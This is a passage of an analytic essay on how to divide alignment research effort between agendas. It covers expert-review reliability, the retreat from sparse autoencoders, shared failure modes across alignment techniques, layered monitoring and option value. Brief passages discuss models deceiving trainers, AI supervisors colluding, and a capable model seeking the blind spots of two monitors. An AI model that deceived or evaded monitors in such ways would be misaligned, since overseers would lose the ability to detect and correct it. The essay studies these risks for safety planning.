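above the mean. But only a fifth of the variance comes from merit, so only a fifth of an agenda's apparent advantage is likely to be real, and 2.83 / 5 = 0.57.

The leading agenda thus looks five times as far above average as it is, even if the judge is unbiased, because an agenda reaches the top of the list partly by being good and partly by getting lucky scores. The leader's margin over the runner-up is exaggerated in the same way. An apparent margin of 1.4 corresponds to a real margin of 0.28 on average, and the leader has about a 59% chance of being the better of the two.

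In the 12-team example, a planner with a 59% chance of picking the better agenda would do worse by concentrating. Putting all 12 teams on the apparent favourite gives 0.341 on average, down from 0.380 when the planner knew which agenda was better. An even split still gives 0.471, because its result doesn't depend on which agenda is better. That is slightly higher than the 0.469 that now comes from putting seven teams on the favourite and five on the other.

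Still, choosing an agenda by noisy expert scores beats choosing at random, which on average yields an agenda of only average merit. A planner who can fund only one agenda should fund the one that looks best, and ignoring expert opinion because it is noisy gives up nearly half of the gain a perfect judge could offer. If the scores are *negatively* related to merit, however, the top-scoring agenda is worse on average than a random pick. That could happen if judges reward training methods that make models look well behaved, and the methods that hide bad behaviour best score highest.

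The calculation also doesn't measure how good the average agenda is. Suppose that an agenda works only if its merit is at least 2. There is then a 13% chance that at least one of the six is good enough, so a perfect judge's pick has a 13% chance of working. The noisy judge's pick has about a 6% chance, and a random pick has a 2% chance. Better judgement helps a lot in relative terms, but a planner who thinks success requires this much merit has good reason to look for a seventh agenda. Resolution's founders seem to be roughly in this position, since they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

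Nobody knows how large the judge's errors are or how high the bar is. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on which model to use. The average pick would be 0.90 above the mean if the judge's error had a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.31 above it if the standard deviation were 4. Evidence on how well experts judge research in other fields could help narrow this range.

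### How much expert reviewers agree

An error twice as large as the real differences is close to what researchers have measured for single grant reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They estimated that a single reviewer's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. In the example with six agendas, reliability is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20.

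Averaging several scores helps. The funders used about three to five reviewers per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.75, a common standard for "good", would take between 8 and 14 reviewers. If the judges' errors are independent, the six-agenda example changes as follows:

| Judges | Reliability of the average score | Apparent merit of the pick | True merit of the pick |
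|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.83 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.70 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Consulting five people instead of one gives a funder more than half of the extra benefit that perfect judgement would bring, and it takes only weeks. Choosing better experts doesn't look like a good alternative, because reviewers whom the Norwegian funders picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than average. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, so replacing the erratic ones wouldn't help much either.

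But the table assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful in alignment, where most judges rely on the same experiments. Suppose that half of each judge's error variance is shared, because the tests they all use miss something that will matter in more capable systems. Adding judges then can't raise the true merit of the pick above 0.73. The judges' scores would also correlate at 0.6, which is much closer agreement than grant reviewers reach. The level of agreement between experts limits how accurate each expert can be, but high agreement doesn't show that they are accurate.

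Discussion can produce this kind of misleading agreement. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) re-created the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications, and found no agreement about their quality. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement before and after panels of reviewers met, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers began at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, because different panels had reached different consensuses. So if the staff of an AI company all favour the same agenda, this may be because they talk to each other.

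Pier and colleagues' estimate of zero agreement may understate how well reviewers agree. According to the researchers' university, UW–Madison, the NIH had funded all 25 applications in the study, some immediately and others after revision, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with other good proposals. *When zero may not be zero* shows that an estimate of zero is likely in such a group even if reviewers agree fairly well about proposals in general. Across the full ranges of applications to the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences, it reports agreement above 0.6.

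In alignment, experts can probably tell a serious agenda from a hopeless one. But the leading agendas, like the 25 funded proposals, have already been through a selection process, in this case years of informal selection, and telling the best from the second best is much harder.

### Two committees for the same papers

The AI conference NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently it selects papers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. In the larger 2021 experiment, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%.

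The committees disagreed on only 23% of submissions because they both rejected most of them. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. The equivalent rejection rate in 2014 was 49.5%. If both committees had chosen at random in 2021, the rate would have been 77%.

The committees did much worse at picking the best papers. One committee chose 29 papers for the conference's two highest categories and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. By Beygelzimer and colleagues' measure, the accept-or-reject decisions were 35% better than chance, but the choice of top papers was only 8% better. They conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Concentrating on one agenda is the most selective choice a planner can make, so the disagreement about top papers counts against premise 3 more than the overall disagreement does.

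Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalyzed its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Their simulation showed that the inconsistency comes mainly from the subjective part of reviewers' scores. Alignment researchers want somewhat different things, so some of what looks like error in alignment may similarly be disagreement about aims, which more evidence wouldn't remove.

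People are also poor judges of their own work. In a survey at the 2021 conference, authors typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26%. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. A funder who asks the leaders of six agendas how likely each is to succeed should expect six inflated answers, and can't assume the most confident leader has the best agenda.

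### Whether experts can predict results

Studies of agreement among experts don't show whether the experts are right, but some evidence on grants is more encouraging. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants, in which grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents. But a reanalysis found that this relationship came almost entirely from the best 2% of scores, and that scores between the top 2% and the top 20%, where the decisions usually fall, predicted almost nothing.

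Reviewers may be able to spot the rare outstanding proposal, or eminent applicants may get both better scores and more citations. Either way, the finding is hard to apply to alignment, because even among the 24 agendas that the *Shallow Review* lists under one problem, the top 2% is about half an agenda.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested prediction directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics including alignment, to judge 45 difficult pairs. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair, and the majority view among the five on that topic counted as the prediction.

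The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), which is about chance. Wen and colleagues also reported that the five people who did best on each topic together scored 60%. That is not good evidence of skill, because choosing the top scorers afterwards inflates the result, just as it does with agendas. If five people guessed independently at random on nine pairs (the average per topic), the best of them would score about 69% on average.

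With only 45 pairs, though, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The judge in the six-agenda example chooses the better of two agendas 65% of the time, which is, if anything, a little too high for experts. A language model that Wen and colleagues trained for the task was about as accurate as that judge.

Predicting a benchmark result also differs from judging an agenda. Experts have years to think about an agenda, and agendas may differ more than two methods in the same paper do. But the benchmark questions all had answers because someone had already run the benchmarks, and no one has the corresponding answers for alignment. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which assembles 11,488 such pairs from 724 leaderboards, also calls the outcomes very hard to predict, but says researchers still form useful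 intuitions from earlier work. That seems plausible for small steps within an established line of research, but less so for a choice between whole approaches.

### What safety researchers favour

A planner who wants to average many opinions could start with *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked 53 experts about 105 areas of AI safety and security research. The experts rated each area's importance and tractability out of 5, and the survey multiplied the two averages to get a score for promise out of 25. Capability forecasting, or predicting what future AI systems will be able to do, scored highest. Six of the top ten areas involved better tests of dangerous capabilities, and practical evaluation and monitoring scored higher than theory.

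The exact order means very little. Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.70 from nine raters, while tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks scored 19.13 from only four. If one of those four had given one more point for importance, cyberattack tests would have scored 20.19 and ranked above monitoring. With 53 people spread across 105 areas, the ratings are a useful list of broad preferences, but they can't identify the best area.

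The survey's top-ranked areas are also mostly ways of finding out how dangerous a system is. A better test of whether a model can attack computer networks doesn't make the model behave as its developers intend. The survey is therefore better evidence for improving the tests than for concentrating on any of the agendas they would be used to evaluate. The experts' preference seems sensible, given how weak the feedback in alignment is.

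*Community polls on alignment controversies*, a 2026 series of polls of the public and a panel of 15 alignment researchers, reports that many people its organisers had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. Anyone who defends a choice of agenda by appealing to expert consensus should therefore first check that the consensus exists.

### A favourite that did worse than expected

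Past bets also show how long it took to discover that a favoured approach was weaker than it looked. The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an interpretability tool. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand, so that they could read off which concepts the model was using.

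In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

They had asked whether SAEs could do something useful that simpler tools couldn't. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests that used unfamiliar tricks to get past its safety training. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one property in a model's internal activity. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 of a different kind to test how well each method generalised.

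The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs helped the team find misleading patterns in its data, although the team thought it could probably have found these in other ways.

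Smith and colleagues said that this experiment alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also relied on negative results from other groups. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods. That paper isn't fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. But a separate group later found further evidence against SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs in an artificial case where the true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of them.

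In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers admit that they were "initially tricked by promising results", and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong simple method to compare against. This tends to happen when a method attracts people through early results that are partly due to luck or weak comparisons. Careful testing then lowers the estimate of how well the method works.

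SAE researchers had also been measuring the wrong thing. Much of their work tried to improve the trade-off between using few features and reproducing the model's activity accurately. Smith and colleagues now advise researchers to do much less of this and to study why SAEs fall short on practical tasks. Even on models they could already examine, researchers could make steady progress on this trade-off without making SAEs much more useful. Measures meant to predict how a method will work on superintelligent systems could mislead researchers in the same way, and the problem would be much harder to notice.

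The team ran a fair test and acted on the result, so the disappointment was with the idea rather than the institution. But the result was clear evidence against only the ambitious version of the idea. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations, and say that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that researchers could fix. By late 2025, the team had also changed its broader aims. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move over the previous year from reverse-engineering whole models to working on problems where researchers can measure progress on a related practical task.

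### A theory programme that ran short of time

MIRI made a bigger change with much less experimental evidence. In 2024, it announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about people solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt development of the most advanced AI. A member of its communications team later wrote that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before".

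MIRI's reason for stopping combines judgements about the research and the deadline. A theory could be sound but take too long to develop, and abandoning it would then be little evidence against it. MIRI's new priorities also depend on how much good it thinks policy work can do. So this case doesn't show that the ideas were wrong or that the institution failed, since it may be sensible for an organisation to stop work it no longer expects to finish.

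No experiment like the one with linear probes could have settled the matter, because a theory may yield nothing usable until it is nearly complete. People working on such a theory have to judge for themselves whether they are making progress, and the NeurIPS authors' predictions suggest that such judgments can be badly wrong.

### Whether dropping a bad bet vindicates concentrating

Someone who favours concentrating effort could reply that these cases show exploitation working well. People backed what looked best, discovered its weaknesses and moved on. On this view, a planner can start with the wrong agenda as long as they notice the mistake soon enough.

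For SAEs, this is largely fair. No committee could have known the experimental results in advance, and getting them took serious work on SAEs. But the experiments also needed an alternative for comparison. If the team had compared its newest SAEs only with its older ones, it would have seen steady improvement. Comparing them with a linear probe revealed the problem. Linear probes take few resources, and people had kept using them while more of the field's attention went elsewhere. That is a good reason to continue some work on alternatives to the favoured agenda, even if they get only a small share of the effort.

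The number of people who work on a favoured agenda also matters. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says that mechanistic interpretability, the wider project that includes SAEs, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Smith and colleagues suspect that the interpretability community has put too much effort into SAEs. The field might have learned nearly as much with far fewer people working on them, because one careful comparison can change everyone's estimate of how promising an agenda is.

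We also mainly hear about the mistakes that people corrected. If an agenda kept its funding because nobody found a test that it could fail, it would still look like a success. People may also have dropped good ideas, as the Manhattan Project did with the centrifuge. The *Shallow Review* website moves inactive agendas to its "Graveyard" section, but an agenda can become inactive because its leader took another job or its money ran out. Without knowing why each one stopped, we can't use that list to estimate how reliably the field discards bad ideas and keeps good ones.

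Correcting a bad choice also takes time, and a short timeline leaves little of it. Suppose a new training method has to be ready by June 2027, and a planner who commits to one agenda in November 2026 needs six months to find out that it doesn't work. The planner would find out in May 2027, with one month left to develop something else. If the deadline were June 2029, they would have about two years.

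## Whether the alternatives would fail for the same reasons

Backing a second alignment agenda protects against having picked the wrong favourite only if the second might work in cases where the favourite fails. Suppose both agendas reward a model for good behaviour, and the main danger is a model that behaves well only to get the reward. The two agendas would then tend to fail together, so backing both would give much less protection than if their failures were independent.

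For agendas A and B, the chance that at least one works is

P(A works) + P(B works and A fails).

With 12 teams split evenly, A had a 0.311 chance, B had a 0.233 chance, and at least one worked 47.1% of the time if they were independent. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a common cause that defeats both, and that each agenda keeps the same overall chance. When the common cause is absent, their chances must then be twice as high, at 0.622 and 0.466. The chance that at least one works falls to

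0.5 × (1 − 0.378 × 0.534) = 0.399,

which is barely better than the 0.380 from putting every team on A.

| Chance of a common cause | All 12 teams on A | Even split | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.380 | 0.471 | 0.474 (7 on A, 5 on B) |
| 25% | 0.380 | 0.447 | 0.450 (7 on A, 5 on B) |
| 50% | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.404 (8 on A, 4 on B) |
| 60% | 0.380 | 0.363 | 0.380 (12 on A) |

Concentrating becomes the best choice once the probability of the common cause exceeds about 59%. At 60%, A with all 12 teams works 95% of the time when the common cause is absent, so working on B as well would add almost nothing.

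A less promising agenda can be the better second choice if it doesn't share the favourite's cause of failure. Suppose agenda C is half as promising as B, with a ceiling of 0.15, but the common cause doesn't affect it. Putting nine teams on A and three on C gives a 0.409 chance of success, slightly more than any division between A and B achieves when the common cause has a 50% chance. A planner choosing a second agenda therefore needs some idea of why the favourite might fail.

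### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out which alignment techniques share weaknesses, a question they believed nobody had studied directly. They chose seven techniques. Four are familiar: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, debate and Scientist AI. The others are:

- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up doing the task better than its supervisor could.
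- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail to keep people safe:

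- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, for example in lost performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models start pretending to share people's goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other areas, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code.
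- Checking: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: what the model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "Fails" means that Dung and Mai see a real chance of failure under that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
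| Human feedback | – | Fails | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Fails | – | – | – | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | – | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |

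The same conditions threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. All three fit easily into the way companies already train models. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition that threatens both is dangerous generalisation.

These entries are Dung and Mai's judgements, based on the literature rather than on experiments, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". For example, they think collusion can't undermine human feedback because only people give the feedback, whereas an AI evaluator might collude with the model it scores. They think debate can withstand deception because mathematical results show that honest debaters can win, at least under idealised assumptions. That entry looks optimistic, because dishonest debaters in Barnes's experiments won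 with arguments too long for anyone to check.

Their table is also inconsistent with their text in places. The table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both, because the AI systems working on different parts of a task could deceive people or collude. They later add that early deception could defeat every technique except debate and Scientist AI. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses, not two, and no longer belongs with Scientist AI among the techniques with the fewest. Scientist AI would also have extreme capability as a weakness, which the table leaves unclear.

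The columns are also broad enough to make some techniques look more alike than they are. Human feedback fails on capability because people can't judge the work of a system far more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong generalisation could fail if a sudden jump in capability left the current model too weak to supervise the next one. If AI became superhuman gradually, human feedback might fail while weak-to-strong generalisation still worked, so the two complement each other better than their rows suggest. The number of entries in a row is also a poor measure of how likely a technique is to fail, because one very probable condition could matter more than five improbable ones.

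### Tests of shared failure

Nobody can yet test whether two agendas would fail together on a superintelligent system, but researchers have studied shared failure in simpler systems. In a classic 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

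Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated this with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screen. When they ran those 48 on a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent.

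Combining programs still helped a lot. In a million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once, so shared mistakes caused nearly all of the remaining failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who covered 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

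Programs written in different languages by different companies' models failed in the same places, and Ron and colleagues traced many of these shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Alignment agendas that share no methods could likewise all fail at the hardest part of the alignment problem.

Research on language-model safeguards suggests the same. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) couldn't show that any pair they tested was reliably diverse, though a second safeguard can still help. They attributed much of the overlap in failures to some cases being harder than others.

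Shared mistakes may also become more common as AI improves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. In weak-to-strong training across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more when it differed more from its weaker supervisor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

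This matters for any agenda in which one AI checks another, including AI feedback, debate and much monitoring. Dung and Mai treat collusion as the main danger when AI systems supervise each other, but two models with the same blind spot can miss the same problem without colluding. But these studies used ordinary questions with known answers, so they don't show how often models would overlook the same dangerous behaviour.

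The evidence that agendas work can be correlated too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a model is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

The studies make full independence hard to believe, but redundancy remained useful in the programming experiments. None of the studies gives a value for the common cause in the 12-team example. A planner who assumes independence will probably overestimate what the second agenda adds, so the 0.471 for the even split is better read as a favourable case than as a central estimate.

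### Rival solutions and layers

Some agendas are rivals because each would be the basis for building the whole system, so developers would choose one. Others are layers that developers can use together on the same system. Dung and Mai contrast the search for one extremely dependable technique with "defence in depth", which uses several overlapping protections to keep people safe even if some fail.

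A single technique with a 1% chance of failing leaves a 1% risk of disaster. Ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing leave a risk of only one in ten billion, if their failures are independent and disaster requires all of them to fail. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, the same as using just one of them.

Between these extremes, what a new layer adds depends on both how good it is and what it misses. Suppose an existing monitor misses 10% of a model's dangerous actions. Developers could add a monitor that also misses 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the existing one. About 5.5% of dangerous actions would then get past both. If they instead added a worse monitor that misses 20%, but whose misses are unrelated, only 2% would get past both. (These figures are illustrative, and they describe actions that a model doesn't choose with the monitors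 in mind. A capable model that wanted to avoid detection would look for whatever both monitors miss.)

Rivals and layers therefore call for different ways of dividing effort. A rival is useful only if it is complete by the deadline and developers can tell that it works, so it makes sense to back a few and give each enough teams to finish. A layer's value depends on how much it would catch that the others miss, so a small team working on a neglected layer may do more good than a large team improving the best layer. Some effort also has to go into testing the layers together, because one layer can affect how another works.

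Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan is mostly a set of layers. He wanted evidence that they don't fail together, but it is still scarce. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which make up much of his plan, so their table can't show how independent his layers are.

Layering is also difficult in practice because most of the techniques that fail differently are hard to combine with the others. Dung and Mai think that human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and interpretability-based methods are largely compatible. Apart from representation engineering, however, these techniques have nearly the same weaknesses. Debate and iterated amplification are harder to add because they assume that a model learns its abilities and aims in the same process, while companies now train most of the abilities first. Scientist AI would need a different kind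 of training altogether. This is a good reason to study how to combine debate with current training methods, as Dung and Mai recommend, although nobody yet knows whether debate works well enough in practice.

### What it costs to be different

In Dung and Mai's table, Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses of feedback training, but they are the only two that fail on cost. These results are probably linked, because methods that fit into present-day training are cheaper when they reuse its data, models and tools, and that reuse also gives them its weaknesses.

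LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, disputes part of this. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a mathematical argument that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in such a system, so developers needn't give up one for the other. The argument depends on stated assumptions and addresses only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. Even if it is right, building the system would still take substantial money and time. Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero's research, told 80,000 Hours that the full mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch. According to 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while a model to match the leading ones would cost billions. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation from NVIDIA of computing power that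 it needed to train and evaluate core components at scale.

A short deadline makes this much more serious. Agenda C was a slightly better partner than B because the common cause didn't affect it. If C has only a 50% chance of being ready in time, its ceiling falls from 0.15 to 0.075, and the best division of effort between A and C gives 0.386. Pairing A with B now does better, at 0.404, even though the two often fail together. So someone who fully agrees with Dung and Mai about shared weaknesses could still prefer a more correlated agenda that will be ready in time.

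Bengio's answer is to produce something useful at each stage. LawZero can fine-tune an existing model to behave more like a Scientist AI, and use an early predictor as a guardrail that blocks actions it considers too dangerous. This would add a layer to other companies' systems instead of competing with them. It might be ready much sooner, but Bengio accepts that fine-tuning loses the guarantees. A fine-tuned model might also keep some of the original model's blind spots, which would make LawZero's approach less independent.

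Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, still made a good case for the guardrail. As Wiblin understood it, Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself because Mythos was the most capable monitor available. Even a much less intelligent judge might be worth adding if it were built very differently. But it would have to be competent enough to recognise the dangerous actions that Mythos missed, and a weak model might not be, even if it were independent.

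Wiblin also explained why most new safety researchers work on improving current systems. If fixing those systems' worst faults lowered the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, that would be worth four times as much as going from 10% to zero. The arithmetic is right and supports doing the available work first. But it doesn't show that the last researcher to join that work does more good there than on something different. And if current methods share a serious weakness, the risk may stay well above 10% however many people work on them.

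### Whether short timelines call for uncorrelated bets

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from short timelines. One argument from the effective altruism community, based on portfolio theory, is that if advanced AI is near, funders should spread their money over approaches whose failures are unrelated. On this view, overlooking good ideas is now a greater danger than backing some bad ones, because money has become much easier to raise. The argument therefore favors approaches from people with different worldviews and standards of evidence, which could include both training AI to care about people and strengthening democracy with citizens' assemblies.

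Portfolio theory is a poor basis for this conclusion. Investors diversify to get steadier returns, but in alignment a steadier result is useful only if it makes success more likely.

It may not. Suppose a planner's whole budget would give either of two agendas a 0.3 chance of success, and half the budget would give half that chance. If the agendas are independent, splitting the budget gives

1 − 0.85² = 0.278,

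which is worse than 0.3. Choosing even less correlated agendas can't fix this. The chance that at least one works can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, and here that sum is 0.3. As with the 12 teams, splitting wins only if returns diminish.

A low correlation with other agendas isn't valuable by itself, because an agenda with no chance of working is uncorrelated with all of them and still useless. A funder who seeks out approaches just because they are unusual could end up with many agendas that can't work.

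Agendas based on different worldviews can still fail for the same reason. Training an AI to follow rules and training it to care about people reflect different ideas of what alignment is. But if developers use the same methods for both, a deceptive model could pretend to care as easily as it could pretend to obey. Citizens' assemblies would fail for different reasons, since they don't depend on any training method. They might help if the main obstacle is that governments won't restrain AI companies. But they wouldn't make a misaligned system safe, and their political effects could easily come too late for a 2027 deadline.

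Bengio reaches a similar conclusion without portfolio theory. He argues that when the stakes are high and nobody knows what will work, it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. He doesn't want companies to stop patching, and says the alternatives would cost a fraction of what they already spend. This is more convincing, because it relies on the idea that the favourite has already received most of the effort it can use well.

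The claim that money is now plentiful could further strengthen the case for unusual agendas. If funders can pay for one without taking anything from the leading agenda, it is worth funding even if it has only a small chance of succeeding where the others fail. But people who can direct an agenda would still be scarce, and the funder might have to take one away from another important project.

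## Keeping reserves and deciding when to switch

The planner in the worked example divides 12 teams between agendas once and leaves them there until the deadline. Real funders can move people when they learn something, so a planner might concentrate on agenda A now and plan to switch to B if A goes badly. The option to switch makes concentrating much safer, but only if B is still available when the planner wants it and somebody notices that A is going badly.

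### What it is worth to be able to change course

The idea of option value, the value of being able to change course after learning more, goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In a standard example, a government can clear a forest for farming or leave it standing. It knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not yet whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. If it waits, it can still choose either option, but clearing the forest can't be undone. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains, comparing the average benefits of clearing and preserving therefore understates the case for leaving the forest alone for now.

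Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes option value as the difference between two averages:

E[max(benefits of each choice)] − max(E[benefits of each choice]).

The first term is the average result for someone who chooses after learning which option is better. The second is the result for someone who must choose now and takes the option with the better average. The difference can't be negative, because a person who learns more can ignore the new information. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, simply used the second term.

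The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*. They compare a chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price for a limited period. A company that invests irreversibly gives up the option to wait, so it should count the value of that option as part of the investment's cost.

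An option is valuable to a research planner only if the planner will learn something relevant to the choice, can still change it, and has enough time left for the change to matter. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if no relevant information will arrive.

Alignment differs from the forest example because the planner faces a deadline and can't simply wait. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where delaying action saves money that might prove wasted but lets the damage grow. A planner can avoid much of this problem by putting nearly all effort into A while keeping a small reserve to ensure B remains usable.

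### A reserve of one team

In the 12-team example, moving one team from A to a reserve on B lowers A's chance of working from 0.380 to 0.374. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that A has visibly failed by a review date, and that B then has a 0.25 chance of working if everyone moves to it. (These numbers are again illustrative. The 0.25 is a little below the 0.285 that 12 teams would reach on B with the whole period to work in.) The reserve adds

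0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

Fisher's formula gives the same answer. If A hasn't visibly failed, which happens 60% of the time, its chance of working rises to 0.374 / 0.6, or about 0.62, and the planner stays with it. Choosing after the review is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.374 = 0.474, compared with 0.374 for the best choice without a review.

The total of 0.474 happens to equal the result of the best permanent division, seven teams on A and five on B, when the two agendas were independent. So if failures show up reliably and early, a planner can put 11 of 12 teams on the favourite and lose nothing. This is probably the best argument for concentrating most of the effort.

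The 0.10 gain depends on B being unavailable without the reserve. If the planner could restart B from nothing and still have a 0.15 chance of success, the reserve would add only 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.04, which is still several times the 0.006 lost by keeping it. The reserve is worth keeping if it raises B's chance of success after a switch by more than about 1.4 percentage points. It would be a bad idea if A achieved nothing with fewer than 12 teams, because the loss would then be far larger.

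Time matters more. If the planner has less time left after the review than B's lead time, the reserve adds nothing. An early review leaves more time but reveals less. Suppose the deadline is 36 months away and B needs at least 18 months after a switch:

| Month of the review | Chance that A has visibly failed | Chance that B then works | What the reserve adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
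| 12 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The reserve is therefore useful only until a date that the planner can calculate in advance. If a training method must be ready by June 2029 and B has a lead time of 18 months, the last useful date for switching is December 2027. For a deadline of June 2027, it was December 2025. A planner in November 2026 who cared only about the earlier deadline should give the reserve team work it can still finish by June 2027.

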